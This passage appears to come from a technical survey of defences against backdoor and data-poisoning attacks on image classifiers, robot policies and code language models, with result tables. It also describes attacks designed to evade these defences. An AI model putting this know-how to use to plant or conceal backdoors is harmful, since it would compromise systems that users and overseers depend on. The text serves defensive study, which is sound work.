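As the filter improved, the generator tended to produce ever larger triggers, which made the clean image hard to recover, so Do and colleagues limited the size of the mask. The generated triggers don't have to match the real one. In a separate experiment, similar searches failed to recover the real triggers of an attack that uses a different trigger for every image. But the search exploits the classifier's weaknesses, and the backdoor is probably among the largest.

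### Results by attack

Do and colleagues tested the filters against five attacks, each with a success rate above 98% when there was no defence. The table gives the attack success rates on CIFAR-10 with each filter in place. The plain filter is trained with only the reconstruction and label terms. The last row shows how much each filter reduced the accuracy of a classifier without a backdoor.

| Trigger | Plain filter | Variational filter | Adversarial filter |
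|---|---|---|---|
| One of 20 small random patches | 2.3% | 2.5% | 2.4% |
| Random noise over the whole image, at 10% strength | 1.0% | 1.2% | 1.1% |
| One of five real pictures over the whole image, at 10% strength | 37.5% | 10.5% | 2.0% |
| A pattern generated for each image | 16.4% | 3.1% | 5.3% |
| A slight warp | 4.8% | 4.0% | 1.2% |
| *Loss of clean accuracy* | 3.3 points | 7.8 points | 4.7 points |

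The table shows that the plain filter removes noise triggers but often keeps picture triggers, even though both cover the whole image at the same strength. An autoencoder trained on photographs has learned to reproduce the edges and colours that make up a faint second photograph, but not static. The gap is even wider on road signs, where attack success rates are 0.03% for noise and 52.3% for pictures. The adversarial filter reduces the rate for pictures to 7.5%.

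The losses of clean accuracy are consistent with the trade-off between preserving the image and removing triggers. The variational filter loses the most because it discards any detail that improves reconstruction by less than the penalty for encoding it. The adversarial filter is trained on examples of what to remove, so it can keep more of the image and still stop most triggers.

The trade-off is much milder on road signs, even though the images are the same size as those in CIFAR-10. The variational and adversarial filters lower the accuracy of a classifier without a backdoor by less than 0.2 points. Road signs are designed to be easy to recognise, so a filter can remove a lot of detail with little effect on accuracy.

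On faces, the attack success rates with these two filters were about 8% to 18%. These figures overstate how often the trigger works, because the classifier is only about 79% accurate on clean faces and some of its ordinary mistakes match the attacker's label.

Even when the attack success rate is low, the classifier may still misclassify triggered images. For the car in front of a stop sign, reading the sign as a yield sign is little better than reading it as a speed limit. Against the generated patterns on CIFAR-10, the variational filter cut the attack success rate to 3.1%, but accuracy on the filtered triggered images was 12.4 points below the original accuracy on clean images.

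Since these filters need the weights and labelled images, they should be compared with defences that use the same resources to repair the classifier. One of them, Neural Attention Distillation, fine-tunes a copy of the classifier on clean images and then trains the original to imitate the copy's internal activity. On CIFAR-10, it reduced attack success rates further than any of the filters did for pictures, generated patterns and warps (to 1.6%, 1.8% and 0.9%), and it lowered clean accuracy by only about three points. However, 35.7% of the patch triggers still worked, compared with under 3% for the filters. Neither approach is clearly better for a defender who doesn't know which trigger to expect.

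Do and colleagues tried penalty strengths (λ₂) from 0 to 1 on CIFAR-10. With small values, clean accuracy and the attack success rate both stayed high. They chose 0.003 because it gave the best accuracy on triggered images after filtering. A defender without triggered images can't run that test, but may be able to reuse 0.003, since the same value also worked best on the study's other datasets. However, all the study's images were 64 by 64 pixels or smaller, and the attackers hadn't designed their triggers to survive the filter.

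### Comparing the answers before and after filtering

To avoid the loss of clean accuracy, Do and colleagues propose filtering-then-contrasting, which runs the classifier on both the original image and the filtered one. The defence discards the image as triggered if the two answers differ, and otherwise uses the answer.

With the adversarial filter on CIFAR-10, the defence missed 0.9% to 5.9% of triggered images, depending on the attack, and discarded about 8% to 9% of clean ones. It discarded less than 1% of clean images of road signs and 16% to 21% of clean images of faces.

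Do and colleagues argue that false alarms affect only how many images the system handles, not its accuracy. This argument is reasonable if someone can check the discarded images or take new ones, but less so for a moving car whose system fails to classify one image in twelve.

The comparison also can't catch triggers that the filter fails to remove, because the classifier gives the attacker's label both times and the defence accepts it. The share of triggers missed is therefore close to the attack success rate with the filter alone. For the generated patterns on CIFAR-10, for example, the two figures are 5.9% and 5.3%.

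### A sparse dictionary instead of a deep network

*CLEANN* (Javaheripi, Samragh and colleagues, 2020) represents clean data with a method between SVD and a deep autoencoder. It builds a dictionary, a matrix whose columns are typical pieces of clean data, and reconstructs each new input as a weighted sum of only a few columns. Different inputs can use different columns, whereas SVD uses the same directions for every input. A dictionary can also have more columns than the data have dimensions.

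Suppose clean inputs always lie on one of two axes, so that (4, 0) and (0, 3) are typical but (3, 3) never occurs. SVD has to keep both directions, so it also reproduces (3, 3) exactly. If a dictionary has one column for each axis and each reconstruction may use only one column, the closest it can get to (3, 3) is (3, 0) or (0, 3), which leaves a residual of 3. The dictionary therefore captures some information about which features occur together, which SVD does not. Like an SVD projection, though, it gives even (3000, 0) a residual of zero.

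Javaheripi and colleagues use this idea in two places. At the input, they cut the image into patches of 4 by 4 or 8 by 8 pixels and express each patch as a sum of wave patterns, from coarse to fine. They then reconstruct each patch from at most 5 of 1,000 dictionary columns. The algorithm picks the column that best matches the patch, subtracts the best fit, and repeats the search on the residual. Before the image reaches the classifier, the defence suppresses any patch whose final residual is abnormal. It leaves the rest of the image unchanged, as do the masked autoencoders that rebuild only part of an image.

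This works on artificial triggers partly because they contain more fine detail than natural images. In one set of triggered faces, the highest frequencies were much stronger than in clean faces. A real sticker in front of the camera may not add this extra detail, so a second module processes the activations of the classifier's last hidden layer. It uses SVD to reduce their dimension, reconstructs the result from a dictionary, and passes the reconstruction to the final layer.

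For road signs, the dictionary in this second module probably adds little, so most of the cleaning must come from the SVD. The SVD reduces the activations to 85 numbers, and with a square trigger the reconstruction may use up to 80 dictionary columns. Eighty columns can span nearly all of an 85-dimensional space, so they can reproduce almost any activations, including abnormal ones.

Chebyshev's inequality, which holds for any distribution, guarantees a limit on the method's false alarms because it limits the share of clean patches whose residuals are far from the average. If the threshold allows at most 0.05% of clean patches to look suspicious, a clean road-sign image with 64 patches has at most a 3.2% chance of containing a suspicious patch. Nothing guarantees that the method will detect a trigger.

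The table shows the results. The last column gives the share of triggered images that the classifier got right with the defence in place.

| Images | Trigger | Attack success rate | Loss of clean accuracy | Triggered images classified correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | White square | 0.0% | 0.1 points | 98.7% |
| Road signs | White square | 0.0% | 0.0 points | 94.7% |
| Road signs | Firefox logo | 1.7% | 0.4 points | 83.5% |
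| Faces | Large square | 0.0% | 0.8 points | 70.1% |
| Faces | Watermark | 0.0% | 2.0 points | 41.4% |

These figures are impressive for a method that needs only 430 to 2,622 unlabelled images and takes less than a minute to set up. The defence can stop the watermark from triggering the backdoor but can't restore the parts of the face that the watermark covers, so the classifier recognises fewer than half of the watermarked faces.

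The settings are somewhat suspect because they differ between triggers on the same kind of image. Javaheripi and colleagues say they chose the settings to keep accuracy on clean inputs high, which a defender could also do, but a test with settings fixed in advance would be more convincing.

Each of the five triggers also has the same pattern in every image. Javaheripi and colleagues didn't test warps, blended photographs or patterns generated for each image. A slight warp adds no foreign object to the picture and may leave every patch looking like an ordinary part of a photograph.

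## Is it better to rebuild only the suspicious part of an input?

A patch trigger usually covers very little of an image. A 15 by 15 pixel icon takes up less than 0.5% of a 224 by 224 pixel photograph. An autoencoder that rebuilds the whole photograph to remove the icon also alters the rest of it, which can lower clean accuracy. If the defender could find the icon, she could replace only those pixels.

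To rebuild only the suspicious part of an input, a defence has to locate a trigger whose appearance is unknown, then fill the gap well enough for the classifier to label the input correctly. *CLEANN* locates the trigger but doesn't restore what it covered.

### Using the classifier to find the trigger

Februus (Doan, Abbasnejad and Ranasinghe, 2020) is an early defence of this kind. It uses GradCAM to compute a heat map of how much each region of an image contributed to the classifier's answer. If a yellow square determines the answer, the heat map should peak there. Februus cuts out the regions above a threshold and fills the gap with a separately trained generative network.

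But the heat map of a clean image also has a peak, probably on the object the classifier has to recognise. *Mask and Restore* (Sun, Pang and colleagues, 2023) tested Februus on photographs of faces, using a newer version of GradCAM. The classifier got 89.5% of the triggered faces right, but its accuracy on clean faces fell from 95.5% to 65.5%, presumably because Februus had removed parts of them. These results overstate how well Februus would work in practice, because Sun and colleagues used the test results to pick the best threshold for each attack, which a defender couldn't do.

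Februus also needs the classifier's weights, and the heat map may not highlight the trigger. *A Closer Look at Robustness of Vision Transformers to Backdoor* (Subramanya, 2024) reports that heat maps highlight triggers well in vision transformers, a newer type of image network, but not in the older convolutional networks. This can't be true of every convolutional network, since heat maps did highlight triggers in the convolutional face classifier that Sun and colleagues used.

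### Locating the trigger with a masked autoencoder

Sun and colleagues' own defence, BDMAE (Blind Defense with Masked AutoEncoder), does not need the classifier's weights. It sends images to the classifier and uses only the labels returned.

A masked autoencoder divides an image of 224 by 224 pixels into a 14 by 14 grid of square patches, called tokens. During training, a random mask hides 75% of the tokens, and the network learns to predict the missing pixels from the rest. It can learn to continue an outline or a texture such as fur. If the trigger is a sticker on a stop sign and the mask covers all of it, the network will most likely fill the gap with more sign, because nothing in the visible part indicates a sticker. The network then never receives the trigger, unlike an ordinary autoencoder, which has to discard it from the input.

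BDMAE reconstructs each test image with 25 random masks, in five rounds of five, and gives every token two scores. For the image-based score, it merges the pixels generated in each round into one image and compares this with the original using structural similarity, which measures how alike two images are in brightness, contrast and pattern within a small window. The similarity is 1 for identical windows and can go down to −1. The score is 1 minus the similarity, averaged over the five rounds.

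The label-based score of a token is the share of the 25 masks that both cover the token and change the classifier's label. Suppose a trigger fits inside one token and the label changes exactly when a mask covers it. The trigger's token then scores 0.75 on average, and every other token scores about 0.56, because three quarters of the masks that cover the trigger also cover that token. The difference is small, and larger triggers are even harder to locate because a random mask is less likely to cover the whole trigger. About 31% of masks fully cover a trigger that spreads over four tokens, and fewer than 1% fully cover one that spreads over 16.

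BDMAE therefore refines both scores. It takes the highest-scoring tokens and masks half of them, choosing mostly neighbouring tokens because triggers tend to be continuous shapes. If the label changes, BDMAE adds 0.05 to the score of each token in the masked half and subtracts 0.05 from the others. If the label stays the same, it does the opposite. After ten repetitions, the trigger's tokens should have clearly higher scores than the rest.

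To restore the image, BDMAE averages the two scores and sets five thresholds between 0.4 and 0.6. If more than a quarter of the tokens reach the lowest threshold, it raises all five until no more than a quarter do. For each threshold, the masked autoencoder regenerates the tokens that reach it. BDMAE then averages the generated pixels and leaves all other tokens unchanged.

### How well BDMAE works

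Sun and colleagues' triggers were coloured or white squares up to 3 pixels wide and, on the larger images, small icons. The table shows the results with the larger of their two masked autoencoders. The last three rows are for subsets of ImageNet.

| Images | Clean accuracy, no defence | Clean accuracy, BDMAE | Accuracy on triggered images, BDMAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 93.3% | 92.7% | 91.1% |
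| Road signs | 98.5% | 98.4% | 96.0% |
| Faces | 95.5% | 92.9% | 91.8% |
| Photographs, 10 classes | 89.5% | 83.9% | 83.7% |
| Photographs, 50 classes | 84.0% | 72.6% | 76.1% |
| Photographs, 100 classes | 82.3% | 69.5% | 73.9% |

Sun and colleagues' claim that BDMAE purifies triggered images without compromising clean ones is fair for CIFAR-10 and road signs. On the 100-class photographs, however, clean accuracy fell by about 13 percentage points, and by 23 with the smaller autoencoder.

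In the last two rows, the classifier does better on triggered images than on clean ones. This is probably because a clean image has no trigger for the label-based score to find, so the label changes mainly when a mask covers the object. The object's own tokens then score highly, and BDMAE regenerates them. With 100 classes, many of them similar, losing a little detail can change the predicted class. Februus seems to have had the same problem with clean faces.

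The image-based score appears to make this worse. On the 50-class photographs with a coloured trigger of 2 by 2 pixels, the label-based score alone gave 76.5% accuracy on clean images and 79.1% on triggered ones, while the two scores together gave 72.7% and 78.3%. The image-based score is more useful on small images with larger triggers, which random masks rarely cover completely.

Sun and colleagues also tried harder triggers. One attack draws different coloured curves or shapes on every image, often in several pieces. BDMAE reduced its success rate from over 98% to 13.0% on CIFAR-10 and 27.4% on road signs. Against a faint square of noise in the corner of the 10-class photographs, BDMAE reduced the rate from 68.4% to 14.3%. Shrinking the image slightly and padding it back to its original size reduced the rate to 4.8%, and the classifier also got more of the triggered images right (83.3%,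 against 73.1% with BDMAE). So BDMAE's more elaborate search isn't always worthwhile, even for a local trigger.

### What a pretrained network adds

BDMAE uses a public masked autoencoder pretrained on ImageNet. Sun and colleagues used it unchanged, with the same settings, on all six datasets, and enlarged the small images to fit. The defender therefore needs no calibration data, where an attacker could hide triggers. By contrast, the input filters from Do and colleagues needed labelled images.

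BDMAE reduced accuracy most on subsets of ImageNet, the collection its autoencoder was trained on, and hardly at all on road signs. The autoencoder's unfamiliarity with the images is therefore unlikely to be the main cause of the lost accuracy. The defender still has to trust whoever trained the autoencoder, much as she has to trust whoever trained the classifier.

### Repairing what a robot sees

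*When Attention Betrays* (Li, Fu and colleagues, 2026) applies local repair to robots. Its defence, Bera, protects policies that turn a camera image and a written instruction into arm movements. The attacker poisons the data used to adapt the policy to a new task. When the trigger comes into view, the robot makes an unsafe movement, such as hitting a teddy bear or colliding with the table.

Bera looks for the trigger in the policy's activations. The policy's image encoder represents each image token by a list of numbers b. From about a fifth of the episodes in which the robot succeeded, Li and colleagues compute the mean μ and covariance Σ of these lists. A token is suspicious if its squared Mahalanobis distance

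s = (b − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (b − μ)

is too large. This is the sum of the squared coordinates along the SVD directions, each divided by the clean variance in that direction.

The distance can detect extreme points that the SVD residual misses. In the earlier three-dimensional example, with variances 9, 4 and 0.01, the point (3000, −2, 0) had a residual of zero, but its s is about a million. The distance still misses the trigger (4, 0, −0.1), which produced the point (7, −2, 0). That point's s is only about 6.4, and 1% of clean points score above 11.3 if the data are normally distributed.

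Li and colleagues noticed that a trigger hardly changes the encoder's attention in its early layers but attracts attention in the deeper ones. Bera therefore sorts the image tokens in each deeper layer into six groups by the attention they receive. Of the suspicious tokens, it keeps only those that fall into a most-attended group. Six is the number of joints in the robot's arm, which has no obvious connection to how image tokens should be grouped.

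A masked autoencoder, adapted to images from the robot's task, then regenerates the remaining suspicious parts. Unlike BDMAE's decoder, this one also receives a summary of the complete image, including the trigger, so some information about the trigger could reach the rebuilt image.

The main tests used two policies, OpenVLA and DexGraspVLA, and a checkerboard covering 10% of the camera's view. The table gives the number of trials out of 30, first without a defence and then with Bera.

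| Task | OpenVLA: success without trigger | OpenVLA: unsafe action with trigger | DexGraspVLA: success without trigger | DexGraspVLA: unsafe action with trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grasp a drink can | 28 → 27 | 29 → 2 | 28 → 27 | 29 → 1 |
| Lift a cube | 23 → 22 | 28 → 1 | 26 → 26 | 27 → 3 |
| Pull out a tissue | 22 → 21 | 28 → 1 | 23 → 23 | 28 → 4 |
| Shake hands | 26 → 26 | 27 → 2 | 28 → 27 | 28 → 2 |

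Bera never reduced the number of successes by more than one in 30 trials, a difference too small to measure with so few trials. The drop in unsafe actions is far too large to be due to chance. DeDe, a defence that masks and rebuilds random parts of the image, left 59 unsafe actions in 120 trials with OpenVLA and 47 with DexGraspVLA, while Bera left 6 and 10.

Li and colleagues also changed parts of Bera to see which mattered. They scored each version by averaging the success rate without a trigger and the share of triggered trials with no unsafe action. The full method scored 87.5 across the four tasks. It scored 78.8 without the attention filter and 68.3 with zeros in place of the reconstructed tokens. Choosing tokens at random instead of by distance gave the lowest score, 57.5, so finding the right tokens contributed most.

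Preventing the unsafe action doesn't always restore the right one. With DexGraspVLA, the robot completed its task in 89 of 120 triggered trials, so in about 20 others it presumably failed without doing what the attacker wanted. Bera also did worse when the trigger was a red bottle cap, which Li and colleagues attribute to the cap fitting naturally into the scene. This matches the results on in-distribution triggers in Breakout.

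### Triggers that cover the whole image

Neither Sun and colleagues nor Li and colleagues tested a trigger that covers the whole image. Sun and colleagues name this as a limitation, and it follows from BDMAE's design. If an attacker blends a faint cartoon into the entire photograph, every random mask leaves a quarter of the cartoon visible. That may be enough to keep the attacker's label, in which case the label-based score gives little information about where the trigger is. The autoencoder may also continue the cartoon from the visible tokens, as it would any other texture. Even with perfect scores, BDMAE regenerates at most a quarter of the tokens, so at least three quarters of the cartoon would remain.

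Defences that don't need to locate the trigger can avoid this problem. Some blur the whole image or add noise to it, then restore it with a diffusion model, a generative network that turns noise into a realistic image in many small denoising steps. The restoration is meant to bring back ordinary detail but not the trigger.

*SemPurify* (Yu, Meerza and colleagues, 2026) compares several of these methods with BDMAE. ZIP blurs the image before restoring it. SampDetox adds weak noise everywhere and stronger noise where a trigger seems visible. The new method, SemPurify, also blurs the image, but it guides the restoration with tags for the original image, such as "church" or "sky", and more detailed features that the tagging network extracts from it. The table shows attack success rates on CIFAR-10.

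| Trigger | No defence | BDMAE | ZIP | SampDetox | SemPurify |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small patch | 100% | 0.7% | 0.9% | 1.0% | 0.9% |
| Small patch, trained to survive changes to the image | 100% | 16.1% | 0.8% | 1.1% | 0.1% |
| Noise over the whole image | 100% | 30.5% | 1.6% | 0.7% | 1.2% |
| Cartoon over the whole image | 99.6% | 97.0% | 1.2% | 1.2% | 2.4% |
| Slight warp | 99.8% | 57.3% | 9.1% | 0.5% | 1.4% |
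| *Average clean accuracy* | 89.4% | 88.3% | 75.7% | 78.1% | 86.3% |

BDMAE hardly affected the cartoon, as its design would suggest. It kept the most clean accuracy, but a defence that barely changes an image also leaves any trigger largely intact. The warped images still had an average structural similarity of 0.99 to the originals after BDMAE processed them, and more than half the triggers still worked.

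These figures come from a team promoting a rival method, though their result for BDMAE on ordinary patches agrees with Sun and colleagues' own. The diffusion methods are also less dependable than they appear in the table. On larger photographs, attacks using whole-image noise still succeeded 97.7% of the time after SampDetox was applied. When Sun and colleagues tried DiffPure, an older diffusion method designed for adversarial examples, on patch triggers in CIFAR-10, about 16% of the attacks still succeeded, compared with less than 1% with BDMAE.

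Local repair had its clearest advantage on road signs with an ordinary patch. With BDMAE, the classifier got 97.7% of the triggered signs right, against 92.8% with SemPurify and 54.0% with SampDetox. But on photographs of 256 by 256 pixels, average clean accuracy was 80.7% with BDMAE and 83.7% with SemPurify. So rebuilding only part of an image doesn't always do less damage, perhaps because BDMAE often picks the wrong part.

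As with the autoencoders, keeping detail in SemPurify conflicts with removing the trigger. Yu and colleagues tested the two kinds of guidance separately and together on larger photographs with a cartoon blended in. With tags alone, the attack success rate was 0.3%, but clean accuracy was only 56.8%. With the detailed features alone, the attack success rate was 7.0% and clean accuracy was 73.4%. The features come from the image before blurring, so they probably carry some of the cartoon along with the useful detail. With both, the attack success rate was 6.1% and clean accuracy was 79.4%.

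Speed matters too, especially for a car or a robot. On one A100 graphics processor, Yu and colleagues measured 0.21 seconds per image for BDMAE, 0.51 for SemPurify, 1.04 for ZIP and 12.2 for SampDetox. Even BDMAE, the fastest of these, could handle only about five images a second, partly because it queries the classifier nearly 50 times for each one. ZIP can be much faster on small images because its software packs 64 of them into a single input for the diffusion model, according to *BDFirewall* (2025). This doesn't help someone who needs an immediate answer about one image.

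Sun and colleagues suggest handling whole-image triggers by transforming the entire image before BDMAE searches it, but they didn't test this combination. The transformation would alter every pixel of every clean image, so the defender would lose at least part of the benefit of local repair.

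## Can SVD find or remove a backdoor inside the network?

SVD can use a network's activations to find poisoned training examples, provided that training has made these examples stand out from clean ones with the same label. The defender is usually an honest trainer who has unknowingly used a poisoned dataset. She has no trusted clean inputs, but she can read the activations, delete suspicious examples and train the network again.

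In an SVD of clean inputs, the leading directions describe clean data, so whatever lies outside them is suspicious. But when the data mixes clean and poisoned examples, the poisoned ones can create the leading direction. With 10% contamination, the mobile-phone defence failed against the BadRL trigger because the fitted subspace included the trigger. The same effect can be used to detect poisoned examples.

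### The spectral-signatures algorithm

Tran, Li and Mądry (2018) turned this into an algorithm in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*. The defender must supply an upper limit ε on the share of poisoned examples in a class.

1. Train the network on the whole dataset.
2. Take all the examples with one label and record the activations h of a late hidden layer for each.
3. Subtract the mean activation h̄ and find the direction v in which the centred activations vary most, using SVD.
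4. Give each example the score ((h − h̄)·v)², its squared coordinate along v.
5. Delete the examples with the highest scores, up to a share of 1.5ε.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 for every label, then train a new network on the remaining data.

The defender has to treat every label this way because she doesn't know which one the attacker chose, so with ε = 10% she deletes 15% of the whole dataset.

For example, suppose ten training images have the label "speed limit", but two of them are stop signs with a yellow square. The hidden layer has two units. The eight clean images have activations (2, 1), (2, −1), (−2, 1) and (−2, −1), with two images at each point, and the poisoned images have (1, 5) and (−1, 5). The mean is (0, 1). After centring, the squares of the first coordinates add up to 34 and those of the second to 48, and the coordinates are uncorrelated, so v points along the second axis. Both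 poisoned images score 16, and the clean ones score 0 or 4. With ε = 20%, the defender deletes three images, two poisoned and one clean.

Now suppose the poisoned activations are slightly closer, at (1, 4) and (−1, 4). The sums of squares are then 34 and 33.6, so v is the first axis. Every clean image scores 4 and both poisoned images score 1. The defender deletes three clean images and keeps both poisoned ones, even though the second coordinate still separates the two groups perfectly.

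### How far apart the groups must be

Let Δ be the difference between the average clean and average poisoned activations. If a fraction ε of the activations is poisoned, the poison adds ε(1 − ε)‖Δ‖² to the variance along Δ, just as a trigger in the calibration data does. In the example, it adds 4 when ‖Δ‖ is 5 but only 2.56 when ‖Δ‖ is 4, which is too little to make Δ the leading direction.

Tran and colleagues prove a condition under which the method works. Suppose neither the clean nor the poisoned activations have a variance above σ² in any direction. If

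‖Δ‖² ≥ 6σ²/ε

then some threshold on the coordinate along v separates the groups, in the sense that less than a share ε of the clean examples lie above it and less than a share ε of the poisoned ones lie below. The required distance is about 7.7σ if 10% of the class is poisoned, 11σ if 5% is, and 24.5σ if 1% is. Rare poison therefore has to stand out much more.

The condition is sufficient but not necessary. In the example it would require a distance of about 11, but 5 was enough. The condition also doesn't quite guarantee that the deletion step works. With ε = 10%, clean examples making up almost 9% of the class could have the highest scores. Deleting 15% of the class would then remove only about 6 of the 10 percentage points of poison.

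### Results on CIFAR-10

CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training images per class. Tran and colleagues added 250 or 500 images from another class, each with a small trigger such as a single coloured pixel or an X, and labelled them as the target class. The table shows five of the attacks with 250 poisoned images. The last column gives the attack success rate for a network trained on clean data, which is how often that network misclassifies triggered images as the target class.

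| Target class | Attack success rate before | Poisoned images left | Attack success rate after retraining | Network trained on clean data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bird | 74.2% | 57 | 2.0% | 1.2% |
| Cat | 83.3% | 24 | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| Dog | 89.8% | 7 | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Cat (another trigger) | 98.6% | 0 | 8.3% | 8.0% |
| Horse | 99.8% | 0 | 1.0% | 0.8% |

In the main experiments, deleting so much clean data did little harm. The retrained networks had clean accuracy between 92.2% and 93.0%, compared with 92.7% for the network trained on clean data.

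The method left the most poison where the backdoor was weakest. This makes sense if a trigger that the network has learned well also produces a strong signal in the activations. This pattern also limits the damage from missed examples. The 57 poisoned images left in the bird class were too few to install the backdoor again.

Poisoned images should be harder to remove from a class whose clean images vary more, since σ is larger. To test this, Tran and colleagues merged cats and dogs into a class of pets and poisoned it with cars. The method still removed every poisoned image in all eight tests, but cats and dogs may be too similar for this to be a demanding test.

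### Why the same scores fail on pixels

Tran and colleagues also computed the scores directly from the pixels, but couldn't detect the poison that way. Turning off the random shifts and flips that move the trigger around during training didn't help.

A one-pixel trigger has practically no influence on the leading direction of the image data, as a rough calculation shows. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, changing one pixel's three colour values gives a trigger of length at most √3, and putting it in 5% of the images adds at most 0.14 to the variance. Brightness changes all 3,072 numbers in an image at once, so if the overall brightness of the photographs has a standard deviation of only 0.1, the variance in that direction is about 31. The leading direction will therefore describe brightness or something similar.

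Training changes these proportions. The network will classify an aeroplane image containing a coloured pixel as a bird only if that pixel outweighs everything in the image that looks like an aeroplane. The hidden layers therefore amplify the trigger, while discarding brightness and other variation that doesn't help with classification.

Projection on raw inputs can succeed where spectral signatures fail. Projection requires the trigger to lie in directions where clean inputs hardly vary, while spectral signatures require it to cause more variation than anything else does. In the earlier three-dimensional example, the third axis still had the smallest variance when 10% of the inputs contained the trigger (0, 0, 5). Spectral signatures would score those inputs along the first axis and miss the trigger, but projection removes it.

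### Rescaling the clean variation

SVD failed in the second version of the speed-limit example because the clean activations varied more along the first axis than along the second. SPECTRE, which Hayase and colleagues introduced in 2021, addresses this by whitening the activations, or rescaling them so that clean examples vary equally in every direction. The clean variances are 4 and 1, so whitening halves the first coordinate. The sums of squares change from 34 and 33.6 to 8.5 and 33.6, and v is again the axis that reveals the poison.

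The defender doesn't know which examples are clean. If she whitens with the covariance of all the examples, that covariance includes the poison's variance, so every direction ends up with equal variance and none stands out. SPECTRE therefore uses a robust estimate of the covariance, which a small group of unusual examples can't change much. *Towards a Defense Against Federated Backdoor Attacks Under Continuous Training* (2022) constructs a case in which filtering without whitening, or with non-robust whitening, never reduces the share of poison. A defender with trusted calibration data could estimate the clean covariance from that data.

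Whitening doesn't help if the poisoned activations aren't distinctive. In their 2023 work on dataset distillation, Liu and colleagues gave SPECTRE the label of the class they had poisoned. It detected the poison well in some tests, but in others, including one on CIFAR-10, it couldn't separate poisoned from clean examples. They concluded that SPECTRE wasn't a reliable defence against their attack.

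### Attacks without a clear separation

Saha, Subramanya and Pirsiavash (2020), in *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks*, tested spectral signatures on poisoned images that have correct labels and no visible trigger. The trigger appears only when the attacker uses the backdoor. For each of ten pairs of ImageNet classes, they mixed 100 poisoned images with 800 clean ones and deleted the 135 with the highest scores. This removed none of the poisoned images in eight pairs, and 55 and 8 of them in the other two.

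Deleting 135 images at random would have removed 15 poisoned ones on average, so in nine of the ten pairs the method did worse than chance. The speed-limit example with closer activations suggests an explanation. If the leading direction describes ordinary variation among clean images and the poisoned ones lie near the middle of it, the highest scores all belong to clean images. Saha and colleagues also made the test easier for the defence by specifying which class contained the poison.

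The method may have failed partly because they trained only the network's last layer. Tran and colleagues' argument depends on training to amplify the trigger in the hidden layers, which were fixed here. Training only the last layer is a common way to adapt a downloaded network to a new task, so the failure is still relevant in practice.

*PiDAn* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2022) detects most of these poisoned images. It relies on the observation that clean and poisoned activations can overlap but still lie near different flat subspaces. For example, two lines that cross at their midpoints have the same mean, so comparing means cannot separate them, but their points vary in different directions. Grouping data by the subspace it lies near is called subspace clustering.

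PiDAn first projects the activations of a class onto enough leading directions to cover about 95% of their variance. Clean examples are in the majority, so these directions should mostly describe them. PiDAn then applies SVD to the residuals, the parts of the activations that the projection leaves out. An example gets a large weight if its residual lies along the leading direction of the residuals. The defender splits the weights into two clusters and deletes the examples in the smaller one.

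Against hidden triggers, PiDAn identified 95.8% of the poisoned images on ImageNet and wrongly flagged 4.4% of the clean ones. On road signs, the figures were 97.7% and 12.0%. Deleting the flagged images and retraining the network left the attack success rate between 0% and about 13%. PiDAn needs some trusted clean examples, which it uses to centre the activations. Wang and colleagues also used a lot of poison, for example 400 poisoned images with 800 clean ones in each ImageNet target class. With only one poisoned image for every 20 clean ones, the score for the poisoned class fell below their detection threshold.

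The PiDAn paper reports that spectral signatures removed fewer than half of the poisoned ImageNet images, but the comparison isn't entirely fair because that method was allowed to delete only 15% of the data. In a class of 1,200 images, that is 180, so it could have removed at most 45% of the 400 poisoned ones. It removed 101 on average and 174 in the best case. These figures still show a weakness, but a much smaller one than a comparison with PiDAn's 95.8% suggests.

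In *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses*, Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022) confirmed that clean and poisoned activations form separate clusters under a wide range of existing attacks, then designed attacks that suppress this separation. Defences that rely on the separation performed poorly against the new attacks, while the backdoor still worked well and clean accuracy hardly fell. Earlier attacks of this kind required control over the whole training process, but these required control over only a small part of the training data.

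Tran and colleagues described spectral signatures as a barrier that any undetectable attack would have to overcome, and Qi and colleagues' results show that an attacker can overcome it. *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (2023) argues that some such weakness is unavoidable, since the task of finding poisoned examples is well defined only if the defender assumes something about the data or the attack. Assuming that poisoned and clean examples separate in the activations is useful because many attacks satisfy that assumption, but the user of a dataset can't check whether a particular attacker's method does.

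### Recent results on code models

Spectral signatures are still a standard defence for networks that process program code. Le, Le-Cong and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection*, tested them on models that write a short summary of a Python function. When the function contains a trigger, the backdoored model writes the same harmless-sounding sentence. The study used fixed triggers, which are the same piece of inactive code every time; grammatical triggers, which are inactive code generated at random from a set of rules; and adaptive triggers, which depend on the surrounding program. Without a defence, every attack succeeded 100% of the time, even with 1% of the training data poisoned.

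Researchers working on code usually score examples along the ten leading directions instead of one, and delete 1.5 times as many examples as were poisoned. Le and colleagues compared this with the best of 28 settings. The table shows the attack success rates after deletion and retraining.

| Trigger | Share of data poisoned | Usual setting | Best setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 1% | 0% | 0% |
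| Fixed | 5% | 98.3% | 28.1% |
| Fixed | 10% | 100% | 42.1% |
| Grammatical | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| Grammatical | 5% | 100% | 4.3% |
| Grammatical | 10% | 100% | 99.0% |
| Adaptive | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| Adaptive | 5% | 0% | 0% |
| Adaptive | 10% | 39.0% | 13.7% |

Le and colleagues say that the usual setting was not the best in six of the nine cases, and that the best setting lowered the attack success rate by 41.67 points on average in those six. Their own results show a lower rate in only five cases, where the average reduction is 50 points. The choice of setting matters a lot either way, but they found the best one by retraining the model and testing it on triggered inputs, which a defender doesn't have.

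The number of directions mattered most when poison was rare. With 1% of the data poisoned, the average attack success rate was 97.8% for settings with fewer than ten directions and 10.8% for settings with ten or more. This agrees with the formula for the added variance, since rare poison adds little and its direction is therefore likely to be further down the list. Le and colleagues recommend fewer directions for higher shares of poison, but the evidence for that is weak. At 5%, the average attack success rates were 75.9% with few directions and 82.2% with many, each with an uncertainty of more than 10 points.

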